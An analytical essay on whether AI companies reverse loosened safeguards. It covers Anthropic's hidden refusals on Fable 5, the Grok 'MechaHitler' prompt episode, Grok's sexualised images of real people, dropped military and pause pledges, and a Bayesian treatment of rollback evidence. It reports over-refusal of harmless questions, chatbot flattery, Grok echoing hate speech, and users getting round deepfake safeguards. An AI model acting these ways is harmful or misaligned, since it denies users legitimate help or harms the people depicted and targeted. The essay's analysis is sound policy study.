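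The new version would also affect more people. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. It promised to keep that period as short as possible and said it was also tuning its biology and cybersecurity filters to catch fewer harmless requests. On the Wednesday, Understanding AI had asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, though the same question soon received a normal answer. The revised system card says only that the restriction on AI development should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and it omits the earlier figure of 0.03%.

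Anthropic addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the others mostly unresolved. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether. Howard's objection applied as much to the visible restriction as to the hidden one. There was little time to see how well the new arrangement worked, because US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on 12 June for almost three weeks.

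Still, Anthropic had chosen the hidden restriction deliberately, for reasons it could explain, and had described it in its own safety report. It then abandoned the restriction in less than two days without first trying to defend it in public. Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ and the explanation a B-. A company can evidently give up a deliberate policy as quickly as it can withdraw a faulty update. But Anthropic gave up the secrecy, which had become an embarrassment, and kept its underlying aim.

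### Loud users and a cheap remedy

OpenAI and Anthropic responded for much the same reasons that companies had withdrawn faulty updates. Many users were complaining, and the company had something it could easily offer them. OpenAI already had GPT-4o running on its servers, and Anthropic already had a system for passing requests to Opus and notifying users. Even in October, when there was no single outburst like #Keep4o, OpenAI knew that users did not much like the safer ChatGPT, and it could make the next model's tone warmer in an update it was releasing anyway.

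Users got less when their demands were harder for companies to meet. OpenAI didn't restore GPT-4o to free users, which would have required running the older model on a much larger scale. Anthropic thought its restriction on frontier AI development was necessary and kept it. Altman had promised adult content outright, but the plan stalled once it needed dependable age checks.

The complaints in these cases came from people who had run into a restriction or feared that they might. The people a restriction protects usually complain much less. If a less careful developer used Fable 5 to build a dangerous model, the people it harmed would probably never know that Anthropic's filter could have made that harder. The flattery of April 2025 was unusual because it irritated the people it was meant to please, so their complaints pushed OpenAI towards a more restrained model. Bing's testers, who asked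 Microsoft for longer conversations in 2023, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back were pushing for less restraint. A company that reacts quickly to its users will therefore often loosen restrictions quickly, and may find it much harder to restore one that those users were glad to lose.

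## Deliberate relaxations that were reversed and that were not

Elon Musk's company xAI has come closest to testing whether a developer will restore a limit it wanted to remove. In July 2025 it allowed its chatbot, Grok, to make "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the permission. This was a true relaxation, unlike the faulty update that made ChatGPT flatter people. But the next day xAI launched a new model with the permission back in place.

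### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers questions on X, the social network Musk owns, whenever a user tags its account, so those answers are public. Musk had complained for weeks that it repeated the views of mainstream news organisations. In June, Grok answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. He then asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions.

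On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By Sunday evening the company had edited Grok's system prompt, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a politically incorrect chatbot* (2025). xAI instructed Grok to assume that media opinions were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them well. This condition was a weak safeguard, because xAI left Grok to judge what counted as good evidence and had trained it partly on posts from X.

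On Tuesday 8 July Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That evening xAI also stopped Grok from replying on X and announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. xAI reversed this deliberate relaxation about two days after making it, roughly as long as OpenAI took to decide against its flattering update.

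### A relaxation or a bug?

Three days later xAI published a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some of the code behind Grok and accidentally brought back instructions it had stopped using. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on 8 July.

xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produce the bad behaviour. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI wrote, these made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread. If someone had posted hate speech there, Grok was more likely to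 match it than to refuse.

On this account, the episode was mostly the result of a faulty update. None of the three lines is the permission xAI had added at the weekend, although the first closely resembles it. The company had good reason to prefer this explanation, because it allowed xAI to remove the old lines, apologise, and keep the permission.

The timing gives some support to xAI's explanation. The permission had been in the prompt for at least a day before the code change, and in that time users mostly noticed Grok moving to the right. One answer that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The praise of Hitler came on Tuesday, after the old instructions had returned. But for part of Tuesday the permission and the old instructions were both active, and outsiders couldn't separate their effects.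 xAI's tests might have separated them, but its explanation listed the lines it blamed without giving test results. The most likely explanation is that the permission made Grok more willing to offend and the old lines made it imitate the people it was talking to.

Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. In May 2025, xAI had promised to publish its prompts after Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes and the company blamed an unauthorised edit. The line would be missing if xAI had retired it before May, so its absence doesn't disprove the company's account. But anyone reading the published prompts in July had an incomplete list of Grok's instructions, and outsiders often have little other evidence of whether a company has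 restored a restriction.

xAI had already had some practice at this. In February 2025 users found that it had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had undone the change as soon as users pointed it out. After the South African episode, xAI promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Two months later, on its own account, a code change put unwanted instructions in front of the model anyway. The company was quick to undo each of these mistakes but not good at preventing the next one.

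### What happened to the permission

| Date | What xAI did | Was the permission in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| By 6 July 2025 | Rewrote Grok's published prompt | Yes |
| 8 July | Removed the permission and stopped Grok's replies on X | No |
| 9 July | Launched a new model, Grok 4 | Yes, for Grok 4 |
| After the apology of 11 July | Revised Grok's prompt | Yes, with a stricter condition |
| 15 July | Changed its prompts again | Reports conflict |
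| February 2026 | Ran Grok 4.20 with a much longer set of rules | No |

xAI had removed the permission only from the prompt for Grok 3, the model that Grok 4 was replacing. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found it in the new model's prompt two days after the launch. That may have been an oversight. Musk had planned the launch before the scandal, and someone may have written the prompt earlier too.

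The next version is harder to explain that way. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the prompt xAI put in place after its apology still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now only with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Someone had tightened the condition and kept the permission. That was consistent if xAI believed its own diagnosis, which blamed other lines, but it also means that xAI never accepted that the relaxation itself had been a mistake.

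Accounts of 15 July differ. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have removed Grok 4's permission to give politically incorrect answers from its prompt, along with a line giving the chatbot a "fantastic" dry sense of humour. The New York Times analysis summarised by The Decoder found that xAI brought back an earlier prompt with that permission on the same day. Both may be right, because xAI kept separate prompts for different versions of Grok and the Times was studying the public version on X.

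That day's changes also dealt with an after-effect of the scandal. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral joke about MechaHitler and answered "Hitler", repeating a name from posts that xAI had promised a week earlier to take down. The fix, quoted in Willison (2025), told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first version had not been enough.

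The Times also tested Grok's behaviour, since the wording of a prompt is only indirect evidence of how a chatbot behaves. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API with each of the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, three days after the scandal, the newer prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. On 8 July Grok had answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. On 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

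The test recreated old versions from prompts, so it would have missed any instructions that xAI hadn't disclosed, and xAI says there were some. Answers on abortion and discrimination stayed left-leaning, which suggests that prompts have a limited effect. Still, xAI kept pursuing the aim behind the relaxation in the same week that it was apologising for the results.

The permission seems to have gone by the following winter. elifuzz's *grok* (2026), an unofficial community archive, has a Grok 4.20 prompt dated 17 February 2026 that does not include the permission. An older prompt in the archive, which mentions both Grok 3 and Grok 4, includes it. The 2026 prompt allows Grok to discuss statistics about groups but not to use them to rank anyone's moral worth. It also forbids Grok to support slurs or stereotypes about any group, even by making the best case for them. These rules address what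 went wrong in July far more directly than a general demand for evidence does.

So xAI eventually adopted a stricter rule about hateful content but did not become more favorable to political correctness. Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk and X were promoting Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot. The February prompt also left Grok free to produce adult sexual content and offensive content. xAI released four more numbered versions between April and September 2026 and may have changed the rules again.

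### Grok's sexualised pictures of real people

xAI's freedom with sexual content caused a second scandal, which it handled more slowly. On 28 July 2025 the company released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for nudity and sexual material. xAI intended that much. It had supposedly included safeguards against fake nude pictures of real people, but users got round them at once.

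The worst problems came from editing existing photographs. A user on X could reply to a woman's photo, tag Grok and ask it to "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. The practice began around May 2025 and was widespread by late December. In one 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January 2026, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed. In a sample of 20,000 images from the last week of December, about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

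Musk first reacted publicly by laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini, but several governments objected. French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, raised the possibility of banning X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

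xAI tightened the feature in stages:

| Date in 2026 | New limit | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X made images only for paying subscribers | Free users could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's own app and website |
| 14 January | xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users, and anyone using the separate app or website, could still do it |
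| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could use Imagine on the app and website | Paying subscribers kept the feature |

The first of these limits restricted little, since people who paid could still make the pictures. The second was announced as roughly the rule that most people would have expected from the start, but it did not stop the pictures. Reporters could still use Grok to undress people in pictures on 26 January, twelve days later, and journalists were still finding sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's site in June.

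A filter for this job has to decide whether a photo shows a real person and whether the requested clothing is revealing, which is much harder than deleting a sentence from a prompt. That explains only some of the gaps. In 2024, Google took no more than a day to stop Gemini from making any pictures of people. xAI could have switched off photo editing in the same way while it built a better filter, but it preferred to keep a popular and profitable feature running.

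Grok's users were asking for these pictures, and most of the people harmed were women who had only posted a photo, so users were never likely to demand this limit the way they had complained about ChatGPT's flattery. Governments demanded it instead, and they could threaten to block Grok nationwide. But they quickly accepted xAI's assurances. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted its ban on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove particular tools. Malaysia followed on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. These governments had the simplest means of pressure, and they gave it up while the app could still do much of what they had objected to.

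### Three policies that stayed loose

Companies also loosen restrictions by rewriting their policies on what they will build and what customers may do with it. A company can restore an old policy by republishing the text, with no engineering. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each dropped a well-known policy promise between 2024 and 2026, and none had restored it by December 2026.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned weapons development and "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then replaced them with shorter rules that still banned using its services to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply because ordinary people around the world were now using its tools. It added that some national security work fit its mission, such as a software security project with DARPA, the Pentagon's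 research agency.

A wish for simpler rules doesn't explain much, since a short list could still have included the word "military". The second reason explains more, and the work soon went well beyond software security. In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with the defence company Anduril on systems to protect against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified networks. By August 2026 military staff could use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform.

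OpenAI added a limit to one military contract but did not restore its general ban on military use. The contract, which covered classified networks, came just after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Many people accused OpenAI of opportunism, and within days it said it would add wording to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans.

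Google's promise itself came from a reversal. In 2018 thousands of its employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that included a list of things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance technology that broke internationally accepted norms. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025.

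James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google kept a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This is much harder to enforce than a list of banned uses, because staff can argue about whether a particular weapon violates it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google one of four AI contracts like OpenAI's.

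Staff had won the original promise from Google within months, but they had less influence by 2025. In April 2024 the company had fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Without a public scandal, Google faced little other pressure to restore the list.

Anthropic's promise was the most directly about safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards weren't good enough for them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. On this view, a pause by a careful company mostly lets less careful ones take the lead.

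The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. It also kept a weaker form of the old pledge, under which Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the pledge.

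Anthropic has still held models back since then, as with the limited release of Claude Mythos 5. But that was a decision about one product, which the company could reverse at will. When it suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it was complying with export controls, not following its own policy.

These companies probably kept the new policies because they still thought they were right. That matters here because companies reverse a relaxation when something convinces them that it was a mistake, or when keeping it becomes too damaging. No public incident comparable to MechaHitler discredited military work or the abandonment of a pledge to pause. Any harm from military use would probably happen far from OpenAI's ordinary customers, and perhaps in secret. OpenAI also went ahead with its general loosening of ChatGPT in October 2025, except for the adult content, which it never managed to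 deliver.

Google's and Anthropic's reasons also depend on what others do. Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone because its rivals would not pause, and Google pointed to competition between countries. If that is really why they loosened their rules, neither has much incentive to tighten them until its competitors do, and each company that loosens its rules gives the others another reason not to tighten theirs. A government could change this by imposing the same rule on every company, much as several governments forced xAI to act in January 2026, but in this case a government was also the customer asking for looser rules.

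### A model withheld before release

OpenAI did accept a cost for safety in September 2026. It decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it, and loses whatever it would have earned until a replacement is ready. OpenAI also publicly admitted that the model had fallen short, when it could have delayed the release quietly.

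The decision is a welcome sign that OpenAI can resist pressure to launch. After the GPT-4o rollback, the company promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, and this decision gave outsiders at least one example of it acting on a safety concern. But a "bar" for safety may not cover subtler personality faults such as flattery.

But OpenAI had nothing to reverse, because it had never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. No customer had built a product on it or grown attached to it. OpenAI could also keep improving the model or its successor, so it gave up some time and revenue but not its plans. Taking a model away from people who already rely on it is harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in August 2025.

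## How much the rollbacks count as evidence

By the end of 2026, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Anthropic had each withdrawn or restricted something after releasing it, usually within days. One such case would be enough to show that a developer can tighten a restriction on a hosted model after loosening it.

Each rollback also took little effort and was under one company's control. xAI deleted a sentence, Microsoft changed a number, and OpenAI sent users back to weights it had kept. None of them needed a rival's agreement or a new law. Two countries that let an arms treaty lapse can't restore it this way, because each needs the other's consent again.

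If it is settled that developers can restore restrictions, a developer that fails to do so will have chosen not to. Other people can influence that choice, as users, employees and journalists have done before. Governments can go further, as the US did with its export controls on Anthropic's models. Companies also seem to get better at rollbacks with practice. Six weeks after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini because its own monitoring had caught a problem.

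This is a strong argument, and the only doubt left is whether the company would be willing to roll back a change. But the quick rollbacks happened when it was easy to be willing.

### What the quick rollbacks had in common

Five conditions more or less held for Bing, Gemini and GPT-4o. The developer wanted the bad behaviour gone. The harm was visible and embarrassing. The developer could return to an earlier version or use a simple control. No customer is known to have had a contract that depended on the change, and no rival gained much when the developer reversed it.

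A developer might loosen a restriction on purpose to help in a war, to win a government customer or to keep up in a race with other developers. The same conditions look much less secure there:

| Condition | War | Government customer | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer wants the change gone | Unlikely before the war ends | Unlikely while it wants the contract | Unlikely while rivals keep going |
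| The harm is visible and embarrassing | Often secret, and far from ordinary users | Often secret | Perhaps only after an accident |
| An earlier version or simple control exists | Yes, if the developer still runs the model | Yes, if the developer still runs the model | Yes, but the old version falls further behind |
| No contract depends on the change | Doubtful | No | Doubtful, once businesses build on it |
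| No rival gains from the reversal | An enemy might | Competitors can take the contract | Competitors gain at once |

The government column is the easiest to check, because the Pentagon spent much of 2026 negotiating with AI companies. Armed forces have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, a filter that sensibly stops ChatGPT from discussing explosives might also stop an analyst from summarising a report about a roadside bomb.

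The Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026), so the records don't establish that OpenAI agreed to loosen anything. But a customer that asks for fewer refusals is unlikely to complain about getting them, whereas ChatGPT's users told OpenAI that the chatbot flattered them too much.

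Google may have given up some control over its models. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use them on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Both articles rely on reporting by The Information, and Google's contract is not public.

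If that reporting is right, OpenAI could later restore a filter at the risk of losing the customer, while the government might ask Google to loosen a restored filter again, under a contract that obliges Google to help. According to CGTN (2026), the contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions about government operations, so Google would have little power to enforce that limit.

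Anthropic's experience shows how competitors can gain when a company keeps a restriction. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 for keeping its limits on military use. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for keeping a restriction at a real sacrifice, which none of the quick rollbacks required, but it was defending a limit it already had. A company trying to restore a limit it had dropped would have to ask a customer to accept less than it was getting, and the customer would have other suppliers.

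Embarrassment is also less reliable at making companies reverse decisions than the consumer cases suggest. Staff protests ended Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, but Google's leaders went ahead with the classified deal even after news of it leaked in 2026 and close to 600 employees signed an open letter against it, Fortune (2026) reported.

Unlike a change made to please customers, a restriction suspended for a war has a natural time to return, which is when the war ends. That advantage is greatest if the company sets the end date or the conditions for ending in advance. Otherwise a government can point to the next threat, and the company will be arguing with its customer about whether the emergency is over. Much of the harm may also be secret, so journalists and the public may not know there is a reason to demand the restriction back.

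In a race, the longer a company waits to reverse a change, the more it loses by doing so. OpenAI lost a few days of improvements when it returned to GG. A company that had spent a year running AI research agents with light supervision would lose far more by going back to the old rules, especially if its rivals didn't follow. It would also keep whatever it had built under the looser rules, so tightening them wouldn't return it to where it had started. And if a company will tighten only when its competitors do, it no longer controls the decision alone, as half of the optimistic argument assumed.

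### Easy cases and hard ones

Political scientists often have to judge theories from a handful of events, and Harry Eckstein argued in 1975 that some cases test a theory much better than others. Levy (2008) explains in *Case Studies* that a "most likely" case is one where the theory should hold if it holds anywhere, and a "least likely" case is one where it should fail. Success in a least likely case is strong evidence for the theory. Levy calls this reasoning the "Sinatra inference", after the song lyric about making it anywhere if you can make it there. Failure in a most likely case is equally strong evidence against the theory.

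The other two results should change confidence in a theory only a little, since the theory either succeeds where everyone expected it to succeed or fails where everyone expected it to fail.

Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders facing nuclear war had every reason to weigh their options carefully, so the crisis was a most likely case for the theory that states act like single rational decision-makers. Allison found that organisational routines and bargaining between officials explained much of what happened better than the theory did. The same finding in an ordinary budget dispute would have surprised few people and been much weaker evidence against the theory.

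Bing, Gemini and GPT-4o are "most likely" cases for the theory that developers restore restrictions, meaning cases where we would most expect it to hold. If OpenAI had kept its flattering model running for a year despite public ridicule, that would have been strong evidence that it was unwilling to tighten restrictions. It withdrew the model within days, but this is only weak evidence that it is willing, because almost any company would have done the same.

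Bennett argues in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* that a case best supports a broad conclusion when one theory weakly predicts an outcome, all its rivals strongly predict the opposite, and the first theory turns out to be right. The quick rollbacks don't meet this standard, because the competing explanations all predict them. A company would withdraw a chatbot that encourages delusions whether it cared about safety, cared only about its reputation, or merely wanted its product to work. The withdrawal doesn't show which motive the company had, and companies with these different motives would behave very differently if a relaxed restriction were profitable.

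Bennett also suggests looking at how an outcome came about and asking how common the necessary circumstances are. Imagine a voter whose party and opinions all point to candidate A but who votes for B because B is a sister-in-law. That explanation is convincing, but it applies to hardly anyone else. The quick rollbacks are less unusual, since companies often regret their mistakes. But they depend on the company already wanting to reverse the change, and a developer that loosens a restriction for a government or to keep up in a race starts out wanting to keep the change.

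It is hard to judge how difficult a case was. *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies* counts at least 36 articles since 1997 in one journal that reasoned from hard or easy cases, and finds that a case's supposed difficulty is often doubtful on closer inspection. In the 1990s, for example, some scholars argued that norms and culture matter even in military affairs, where they should matter least. Critics replied that these scholars had picked easy cases.

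The same argument applies to Meta's removal of its Instagram tagging feature. Meta was reversing a deliberate choice, which made the removal harder than the GPT-4o rollback. But the company had little to lose, so the removal was much easier than restoring restrictions in a military contract would be.

No single rollback will probably be decisive. Coppedge (2007) argues that political science has no truly crucial cases, because political events have many causes and theories about them hold only with some probability. The same applies to company decisions, so it makes more sense to calculate how far each case should shift an opinion.

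### The inference in numbers

All the probabilities here are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the point is to see how the reasoning works and which guesses matter.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that developers would restore a restriction they had loosened on purpose, once the reason for loosening it had passed or the harm had proved worse than expected. Out of 200 possible worlds, developers would then restore such restrictions in 100 and not in the other 100.

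Suppose a developer releases a faulty update. In the 100 worlds where developers restore restrictions, say the developer repairs it quickly in 95. In the 100 worlds where they don't, say it does so in 85. The second figure is high because a company that would never reverse a profitable relaxation of its restrictions still has good reason to fix an embarrassing mistake. Neither figure is 100 because companies sometimes miss their own faults.

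The quick repair leaves 180 possible worlds, and developers restore restrictions in 95 of them. The probability that they restore restrictions therefore rises from 50% to 95/180, or about 53%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result with less counting. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.12 to 1, a probability of 53%, as before.

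Three quick repairs multiply the odds by 1.12 three times, or by about 1.40, which raises belief to 58%. This assumes that, if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning of one company's repair would not change how likely we thought the next one was. That assumption is generous, because Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all faced similar publicity and sell to buyers who care about reputation. If the same reasons would have led all three to repair their mistakes whenever one did, the second and third cases add nothing and belief stays at 53%. The right figure is presumably between the two.

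Here are some other cases, with two different starting beliefs:

| Observation | Probability if developers would restore restrictions | Probability if they would not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty update repaired quickly | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% | 22% |
| Three repaired quickly, if independent | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.40 | 58% | 26% |
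| One faulty update not repaired quickly | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% | 8% |
| A relaxation reversed after it caused trouble | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 71% | 38% |
| A relaxation kept after it caused trouble | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 38% | 14% |
| A relaxation kept after the reason for it had gone | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 31% | 10% |
| A relaxation kept while the reason for it remained | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 48% | 19% |

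The first and third rows show Levy's asymmetry. A quick repair raises a 50% belief by 3 points, while a failure to repair lowers it by 25. One reversed relaxation raises the same 50% belief by 21 points, and it would take more than eight independent quick repairs to raise it as much.

The last two rows are fair to companies that have kept their looser policies. Google dropped its list of banned uses because countries were competing over AI, and they still are. If Google hasn't restored the list, that is weak evidence of what it would do if the competition ended. It would be much stronger evidence against restrictions being restorable if the reason for a relaxation had plainly gone and the company kept it anyway.

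The conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief. Someone who begins 20% confident that restrictions can be restored should be only 38% confident after seeing a relaxation reversed. A sceptic and an optimist can therefore agree on every likelihood ratio and still disagree afterwards.

The 0.85 is the most debatable guess. An optimist might lower it to 0.60, thinking that companies too greedy or careless to restore a restriction would also be slow to fix their mistakes. One quick repair would then raise belief from 50% to 61%, and three independent ones would raise it to 80%, a substantial case for optimism. If the figures were instead 0.99 and 0.97, because nearly every company fixes public embarrassments, three repairs would raise belief from 50% to only about 52%.

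The higher figures fit the record better. xAI quickly removed embarrassing instructions from Grok in February, May and July of 2025, and still kept returning to the aim behind its July relaxation. One company doesn't settle the matter, but xAI is a plain example of a company that is good at repairing mistakes and has little interest in restoring a limit, which would be fairly unusual if the figure of 0.60 were right.

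The table also simplifies reversals. xAI removed its permission for politically incorrect claims on 8 July and restored it with a new model the next day. It makes no sense to count that as a reversed relaxation, worth 21 points. It is better to wait a few months before assigning a case to a row.

Even a reversal that lasts may have been easy. Meta might well have dropped a three-day-old feature even if it would refuse to give up something valuable. If the probability of such a reversal is 0.60 for a company that would give up something valuable and 0.45 for one that would not, observing it raises belief that the company would do so from 50% to only 57%. If a company reversed a relaxation it had built its business on, over a big customer's objections, the probabilities might be more like 0.30 and 0.05, which would raise belief from 50% to 86%.

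### Why the collection gives no rate

The cases of Bing, Gemini and GPT-4o are famous because the companies reversed course. Suppose companies quickly reversed ten harmful changes between 2023 and 2026. That would be 83% of the harmful changes if there were 12 in all, but 5% if there were 200. The list of ten rollbacks would be the same in both cases.

Even the modest gain in the calculation depends on how the case was chosen. The 53% figure assumes that someone picked a faulty update without knowing how it had ended and then found that the developer had repaired it. If the case was chosen because the developer had repaired it, the repair is certain in all 200 worlds, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50%. The existence of such cases is still some evidence, but mainly that developers are able to reverse a change, which is no longer in doubt.

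Choosing cases by their outcome can also produce false explanations. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) describes how scholars trying to explain rapid growth in developing countries often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed or co-opted their workers during their fastest growth, and many concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow.

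Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 by how free their unions were, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. In the wider sample they accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, but earlier studies had left them out.

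The five conditions shared by the quick rollbacks could be misleading in the same way. Many other harmful changes may have stayed in place even though they were embarrassing and easy to reverse. Grok's sexualised pictures of real people, for example, show that embarrassment and an off switch don't guarantee a quick reversal, since xAI had an off switch and didn't use it.

Studying only reversals does work for one purpose, finding out which of the five conditions a quick reversal needs. Levy points out that only cases where the outcome occurred without a condition can refute the claim that the condition is necessary.

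Rapid rollbacks have happened without most of the conditions. Meta quickly withdrew a feature it had meant to build, so the developer need not have made a mistake. OpenAI withdrew its version of o4-mini without any public embarrassment. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 while customers were using it and competitors stood to gain, because the government had left it no practical alternative. Only the technical condition held every time. The developer always had an old version, a switch or a setting ready to use. This supports building such controls before loosening restrictions, though a company that has them may still choose not to use them.

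The true rate could be higher or lower than the known cases suggest. Companies probably fix many small faults without telling anyone, and counting those would make them look more responsive. Counting harms that nobody noticed, or that drew too few complaints, would make them look less responsive. On the r/ChatGPT forum, Dai and colleagues found that 3.0% of all posts mentioned a recent drop in the chatbot's quality. The figure was 6.6% for posts about companionship and 1.0% for posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but complaints are a poor guide to how much harm each group suffers.

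A rate also depends on which cases are counted. *Insights and Pitfalls* notes that arguments about selection bias often get stuck on which frame of comparison is right. All faulty updates are the right frame for judging how quickly companies undo things they regret, but judging whether they restore restrictions they loosened on purpose requires counting all relaxations. Most of the famous rollbacks don't belong in that second group.

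To estimate how often relaxed restrictions are restored, someone would have to list relaxations as they happen, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and check each one after a fixed period such as a year. Some of this is already practical, since usage policies are public, xAI has published many of Grok's prompts, and OpenAI's release notes record changes to ChatGPT, though often vaguely. Changes to filter settings on a classified military network would be much harder to track, and those may be the relaxations that most need checking.
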